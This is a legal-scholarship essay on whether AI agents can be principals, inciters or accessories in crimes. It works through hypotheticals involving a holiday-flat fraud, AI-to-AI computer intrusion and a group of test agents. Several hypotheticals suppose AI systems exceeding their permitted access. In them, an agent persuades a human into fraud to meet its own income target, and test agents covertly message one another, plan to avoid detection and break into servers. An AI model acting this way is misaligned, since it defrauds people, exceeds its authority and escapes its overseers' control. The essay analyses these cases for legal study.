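In a hypothetical case, a woman called Dana and an AI agent advertise holiday flats that do not exist, and customers pay deposits of €500. For simplicity, the offence is obtaining money through a statement one knows to be false. Hallevy does not discuss this case, so the answers below are inferences from his general theory. They assume that the agent can have the required mental element. Piparo makes a similar assumption in *Criminal Liability Models and Criminal Participation in the Digital*, arguing that machines in the digital environment can make their own decisions and might commit offences even when nobody is using them.

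| What happened | Principal | Other role | A fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They shared a plan. The agent wrote to customers and Dana collected the deposits. | Both | None | The agent believed the flats existed, so it was Dana's tool. |
| Dana persuaded the agent, which ran the fraud alone. | Agent | Dana, inciter | The agent had already decided, so Dana was at most an accessory. |
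| The agent persuaded Dana, who ran the fraud alone. | Dana | Agent, inciter | Dana believed the flats existed, so she was the agent's innocent instrument. |
| The agent knowingly translated Dana's messages. | Dana | Agent, accessory | The agent had joined the plan beforehand, so both were joint perpetrators. |
| Dana knowingly let the agent use her bank account. | Agent | Dana, accessory | The court did not recognise the agent as an offender, so Dana had no principal to help. |

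When Dana and the agent share the plan, the agent makes the false statements and Dana obtains the money, so the components do not overlap. The plan has to be mutual. Case Matrix Network's *Joint perpetration* lists the elements of joint perpetration in international criminal law, which include an essential contribution and a mutual awareness that carrying out the plan may result in the crime. Dana would lack this awareness if she took the agent for an ordinary mailing program, even if the agent understood the fraud perfectly. A court would be very unlikely to acquit her for this reason, and could at least convict her of attempting the fraud through an innocent agent, since she meant to use the program as a tool.

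If Dana persuades the agent and does nothing more, she is an inciter. If she also helps to choose the prices and agrees with the agent on how to divide the deposits, the shared plan makes her a joint perpetrator, even though the agent writes every message and receives every payment.

In the reverse case, whether the agent incited Dana depends on its purpose. Suppose Dana asked for ways to earn more money, and the agent included fake advertisements in a list of twenty ideas without favoring any. If she then chose the advertisements, the agent caused her decision, but probably without the purpose that incitement requires. The case for incitement would be stronger if the agent had been pursuing its own income target, had chosen the fraud as the best way to reach it, and had kept answering Dana's doubts until she agreed.

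The translation case illustrates the disagreement about elements. If the agent also sent the messages to customers, it made statements it knew to be false. On the view in *Two Cases in Complicity*, the agent would then have committed the fraud rather than helped with it. Under a strict conspiracy test, it might still be an accessory because it never joined the plan. An Israeli court using the combined test would probably ask how much control the agent had over what it sent.

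Dana's position is most uncertain when she helps the agent. Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, explains that every American jurisdiction punishes an accomplice for the principal's acts, not for her own help, although in many her liability no longer derives entirely from the principal's. If an AI agent cannot commit an offence, Dana has helped with something that is not a crime. Perpetration-through-another is a poor substitute because she neither decided on the fraud nor controlled the agent. Under the German code, each participant's liability depends on their own guilt, so it would not matter if the agent were blameless in the way an insane person is. But the code still requires an intentional unlawful act by "another". *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* likewise describes the rules of participation in international criminal law as ways a person can bear responsibility.

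Direct liability therefore makes more difference to Dana here than in the other versions, because recognising the agent as an offender would allow a court to convict her as an accessory. This is a good argument for Hallevy's theory, but it does not show that anyone needs to punish the agent. A legislature could instead make it an offence to help an AI system obtain money by deception. Hallevy describes a similar solution in Talmudic law, where punishing accessories required creating offences that prohibited their specific conduct.

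### Two AI systems

In Giannini's example, system X programs system Y to break into a computer, and no human takes part. She holds X liable for Y's later frauds as a natural probable consequence, but the two systems' roles in the break-in depend on what "programs" means.

If X wrote the break-in into Y's instructions and left it no decision to make, Y was a tool and X committed the offence through it. Y can still be guilty of the frauds, which are separate offences. If Y understood the task and chose to carry it out when it could have refused, X was an inciter and Y the principal. If they planned the attack together, and X found the weakness and Y exploited it, they were joint perpetrators.

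X's liability for the frauds depends on what X planned. If X wanted Y to use the stolen access for fraud, a prosecutor would not need to rely on foreseeability, and X could also be an inciter or joint perpetrator of the frauds. If X gave Y a narrow task, such as copying one technical file, the prosecutor would have to show that identity theft was a foreseeable result. This would be difficult if X had no reason to expect personal data on the computer.

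A court would also have to decide whether X and Y are two offenders. In *McDonnell* (1966), an English court held that a company could not conspire with the one man responsible for running it, because only one mind was involved. If X and Y were copies of the same model that shared a memory and a goal, a defence lawyer could similarly argue that X had planned the break-in alone and that Y was part of X, not a partner. Separate memories and goals would suggest two offenders. In Giannini's example, Y went beyond the task on its own initiative, which is fairly good evidence that it was separate.

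A human who had asked X to arrange the break-in could also be liable, one step further removed from the offence, like the man in Hallevy's example who incites a friend to incite an assassin. If nobody had asked for it, and the people who built and operated X had taken proper care, X and Y would be the only possible defendants.

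## Objections and the law in force

The answers in Dana's case assumed that an AI agent can have the mental element of an offence. Many lawyers reject that assumption. If they are right, an AI system can't be a joint perpetrator, an inciter or an accessory, and a court has to find a human offender or convict no one.

### Whether a machine can be an offender

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) gives two reasons for rejecting the criminal liability of AI systems themselves. All existing forms of liability in international criminal law require a mental element, such as intent or recklessness, and Coco holds that AI systems lack the conscious awareness such states involve. He also argues that punishment has no meaning for something that cannot suffer its consequences or feel guilt. He describes this rejection as the dominant position in international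 law.

Hallevy replies, as Giannini explains, that an offender does not need every human skill, only the abilities the law requires. If awareness means taking in facts and using them, a system that does this is aware, whether or not it has consciousness or feelings. He concedes more on punishment. He thinks retribution and deterrence would be useless against robots, although both could still work on the humans who took part. Rehabilitation could mean further machine learning that leads the system to better decisions, and he would keep incapacitation for systems that have proved unable to change.

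The dispute is therefore largely about what words like "awareness" mean. Courts have rarely had to choose between the two meanings, because human defendants who take in facts and use them are normally also conscious. A court could adopt Coco's reading without changing the present definitions, which weakens Hallevy's claim that those definitions make AI liability inevitable. Hallevy's reply also omits the separate requirement that the offence cover the defendant. Offences usually apply to a "person" or to "whoever" does something, and legislatures and courts had to decide that these words included companies. They don't have to decide the same about machines merely because machines can satisfy both elements.

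Lagioia and Sartor, whom Giannini classes as moderates, accept much of Hallevy's argument about the elements but treat liability as a separate decision for each legal system. They discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that a group of artists set up in 2014 to buy one random item a week on an illegal online market. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the program and the pills but later dropped the case, reasoning that public interest in the artwork justified exhibiting the drugs.

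If the artists had wanted the drugs and the program had understood what it was buying, the program would, on Lagioia and Sartor's view, have met the factual and mental requirements of complicity. Two humans in that position would be accomplices, but they hold that the program would not be one, because no criminal law imposes duties on it. They are less troubled than Coco by a machine that cannot feel guilt. They compare it to a psychopath who understands the rules and penalties but has no moral motivation to comply, and courts generally hold such people responsible.

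In his later work, Sartor puts more weight on deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, propose a system of deterrence for AI, separate from criminal law. They argue that even a machine nobody can meaningfully blame may respond to sanctions, because it counts them as losses. Hallevy takes almost the opposite view, that deterrence is useless against robots. Who is right probably depends on the system. An agent that trades shares for profit would count a fine as a loss, but an agent whose goals have nothing to do with money might ignore it.

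A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law takes another middle position, placing AI agents between persons and things. On this view, agents may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, are not culpable, so a court could punish only the humans who failed to build in a mechanism for obeying the law or who delegated carelessly. This would fit German law quite well, because an accessory can be liable there even if the principal is not culpable. If German courts accepted an agent as a possible principal, Dana could be an accessory to its fraud even though the agent would go unpunished.

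### Which human liabilities survive

If Coco's objection succeeds, Dana is still liable in four of the five versions of the fraud. If she shared a plan with the agent or persuaded it to run the fraud, she is the sole perpetrator, because the agent's "decision" has no legal significance. In Coco's view, she commits the offence directly rather than by perpetration-through-another, because an AI system is literally an instrument. If Dana ran the fraud herself, the agent's advice or translation does not affect her guilt.

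The exception is again the version in which she knowingly lent the agent her bank account, because there is no crime for her to aid. Coco reaches the same result in international law for help given to a fully autonomous system. A money laundering charge could also fail, since it usually requires the proceeds of an offence.

Humans can also be liable for what they did together. In one of Coco's examples, a general authorises a strike using a targeting system, a data analyst conceals its false positives and a software engineer overrides its safeguards. All three are joint perpetrators if each made an essential contribution to a common plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime. In another example, an engineer writes an algorithm that promotes posts inciting violence against a minority. The engineer can be liable for instigating the people who then carry out attacks, even without a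 direct connection to them.

Liability for unplanned offences is less secure. In the bank robbery example, Hallevy would convict the robot's programmer of the killing as well as the robbery. Coco considers a similar doctrine in international law, under which members of a criminal enterprise answer for foreseeable crimes outside their plan. He is not persuaded that it can apply when a machine alone carries out the further act, because there is then no further crime for the humans to answer for. By the same reasoning, the programmer would be liable for the robbery, but liable for the death only on the basis of their own fault. Sending an armed robot into a bank is reckless enough to support a serious homicide charge, so the objection would rule out Hallevy's harshest result but still leave the programmer open to punishment for the death.

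Direct liability would matter more in the case of the stopped bank transfer that the agent chose by itself, because nobody else could be charged with attempt.

In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, Kızılırmak (2025) offers a human-centred alternative, based mainly on German law. Kızılırmak concentrates on the negligence of "the person behind the machine" and whether that person breached a duty of care. In one example, the software of a partly automated car misclassifies an object while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver is not criminally liable if the crash would have happened anyway, but if the car left enough time to intervene, the driver's own breach takes precedence over the software's error.

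A court can apply this approach without deciding whether the software was aware of anything, but some harm will have no offender. Kızılırmak discusses whether society may permit certain risks because the technology is useful. If it may, nobody is liable when such a risk leads to harm. Under Hallevy's theory, a court could still convict the machine of negligence. But if retribution and deterrence do not work on machines, as he says, the conviction would mainly be a reason to retrain or withdraw the system, which a regulator could order without a trial.

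### Doubts about using the theory in practice

Some critics focus less on whether machines can be guilty than on whether Hallevy's books would help a court. In *Can Androids Plead Automatism*, a 2015 review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney complains that Hallevy gives no clear summary of the minimum capabilities a machine needs to be an offender. Hallevy calls such machines "strong AI" and leaves readers to work out what that means. Charney also objects that the AI of the time was not advanced enough to meet the legal standards of awareness and volition.

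This last objection is much weaker now that AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks, but the same change makes the missing threshold a bigger problem. In 2015 a court could have excluded almost every real machine without saying exactly where the line was, but now it would have to explain why one agent falls above the line and a slightly simpler one below it.

Norm Pattis, an American lawyer, read the 2015 book to find out whether a computer's ability to learn could make its user liable for incomplete offences or as an accomplice. In *AI and the Criminal Law*, on Pattis Blog, he calls the prose confusing, says that Hallevy lacks "a practitioner's feel for the law" and finds that the case citations don't clarify the arguments. He recommends the book anyway because he knew of no other systematic overview. His complaint about the citations is fair at least for the presumption of intent, where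 Hallevy's authorities require different degrees of foresight and a trial lawyer would need to know which one applies.

The most practical objection is Kim's, that code is hard to trace to individual programmers. Kim contrasts this with companies, where certain acts can be attributed to the people in charge. Kızılırmak raises a related problem with causation. Hundreds of people may contribute thousands of acts to one system, and Hallevy's "but for" test can make many of those acts causes of the harm. Customers may also train the system further after its release, when the original developers no longer control it.

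Tracing fault to a person is easier when someone told the system to commit an offence, because the prosecutor needs to find one instruction and the person who gave it. It is hardest in cases of negligence, where the fault may be that nobody ran a test because several teams each expected another to run it. Direct liability could let a court convict the system without tracing fault to anyone, but it would not help identify the careless person.

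### American and Indian rules on helping

American law makes it difficult to convict a developer merely for supplying a system that someone else misused. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, aiding and abetting generally requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowledge is not enough, even combined with indifference.

Just Security illustrates the difference with two prosecutions. Employees of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on how to pass its moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more, under a statute with a similar intent requirement. According to the indictment in the other case, FedEx shipped drugs for online pharmacies after officials had repeatedly warned that the pharmacies' practices were illegal. But FedEx gave the pharmacies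 the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

Just Security infers that three things matter: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited offenders, and how far the company had shaped its business around those offenders. A developer whose general-purpose assistant writes a fraudulent advertisement for one customer and a birthday speech for another resembles FedEx. A developer that adapts its assistant to write scam messages and teaches buyers how to avoid spam filters is much closer to Backpage.

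In both prosecutions, the principals were people. When the principal is an AI agent, an American prosecutor could try a different federal rule. Under that rule, anyone who wilfully causes an act is punishable as a principal if the act would have been an offence had that person or another performed it directly. This could cover Dana when she persuaded the agent to run the fraud, but it would be a poor fit when she only lent her account, because she did not cause the fraud.

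*Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (Prakruti N, 2023) applies section 108 of the Indian Penal Code to Hallevy's models. Under that section, the person abetted need not be legally capable of committing an offence or have any guilty intention or knowledge. The act need only be one that would have been an offence if a capable person had done it with the abettor's intention or knowledge. An adult who persuades a small child to steal is therefore an abettor, although the child commits no offence. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the Penal Code in July 2024, keeps this rule.

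The rule answers the objection that an AI agent has no guilty mind, but the agent may still have to be a "person". The Penal Code's definition of that word included companies and associations and did not mention AI. Prakruti N suggests that AI robots might be classed as legal persons because they can make independent decisions. A prosecutor may not need to show that the agent is a person if the defendant is accused of helping it. Under the Indian definition of abetment, an instigator must instigate "any person", but a helper only has to intentionally aid "the doing of a thing". Dana could then be guilty of abetment for lending her account, even if the court regarded the agent as a machine with no mind.

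### "Digital co-perpetrators" and new legislation

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, try to reach a similar result for war crimes by reinterpreting existing law. They focus mainly on systems that recommend targets to humans, such as Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. They report that analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male, even though the system had an error rate of about ten per cent.

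Scharf and Bazzy would treat such a system as a "digital co-perpetrator". Programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders could then be accessories if they knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely. The system would not need legal personality and would be much like an accomplice whom prosecutors name but do not charge.

Despite the name, Scharf and Bazzy's version is very different from Hallevy's joint perpetration. Hallevy would count a system as a joint perpetrator only if it had the mental element and shared the plan, but Scharf and Bazzy require neither. A human who shares a plan with an AI system is a principal in Hallevy's theory but only an accessory in theirs, which usually means a lower penalty. Their label mainly gives the human accessories a perpetrator to assist. It would help with a case like Dana's bank account, but only by assuming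 that there is a guilty principal, which is the point in dispute.

They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 as an accessory to crimes during an attack on the village of Bogoro, because he had knowingly contributed to the group that committed them. However, that group consisted of people with their own intentions. The provision on contributing to a group crime refers to a "group of persons", and Coco doubts it can easily be extended to an AI system acting without clear human direction.

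A digital perpetrator is not always necessary. If an officer approves an unlawful strike on Lavender's recommendation, a court can examine the officer's own guilt. The harder question is whether accepting a known risk of hitting civilians is enough to make the officer guilty. Scharf and Bazzy argue for a flexible standard under which it would be. Coco notes that the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, although other tribunals have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

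Legislatures could settle some of these questions, but they have been slow to do so. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, a 2024 article, reports that no major initiative had tried to adapt criminal liability to AI at EU level or in most national legal systems. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, has considered a common instrument on AI and criminal law, and its committee on crime problems produced a feasibility study in 2020. The study is not binding, and even a treaty would normally need national legislation before prosecutors could charge anyone with a new offence.

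### A break-in by a group of agents

The difficulties combine when many agents act at once. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a hundred AI agents on computer security tasks. It intends them to work separately, but some find a way to exchange messages, and a group of them breaks into another company's servers. Nobody at the developer asked them to do this. For simplicity, the offence is accessing a computer while knowing that one has no permission. Hallevy has not written about this case, and the analysis only illustrates how his theory might apply.

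A court would first need to know whether the agents took the servers to be part of the test. If so, they did not know they lacked permission, and none of them committed the offence. Messages about avoiding detection by the other company would be fairly good evidence that they knew they lacked permission.

The messages would also matter to joint perpetration. If one agent proposed the break-in, a second agreed to look for a password and a third agreed to use it, all three would be joint perpetrators because they shared a plan and divided the conduct. If the second agent had instead posted the password for an unrelated reason, and the third had found and used it, there would be no shared plan. An agent that read the messages and did nothing would not be a participant unless it had a duty to act. The court would therefore have to examine each agent individually, and it might also have to decide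 whether copies of the same model count as separate offenders.

The developer's staff had no purpose to break into anything, so they would not be accessories under the American rule. Carelessness would not make them guilty either, because this offence requires knowledge. If the break-in had led to someone's death, for example by disabling a hospital's systems, they could face a homicide charge based on their own recklessness or negligence.

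Two American cases that Just Security describes suggest what a prosecutor would look for. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In *People v. Knoller*, a jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs. The California Supreme Court later explained that the murder charge required that she was aware her conduct endangered life.

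Earlier escapes by the same agents, and warnings from the developer's own engineers, would therefore be important evidence in a homicide case. It would also matter whether anyone was watching, because Coco suggests that a user may be a perpetrator by omission if they realise that a system is causing unlawful harm, have a duty to stop it and deliberately do nothing. That could cover an employee who read the agents' messages during the break-in and let the test continue, but not a colleague who never saw them.
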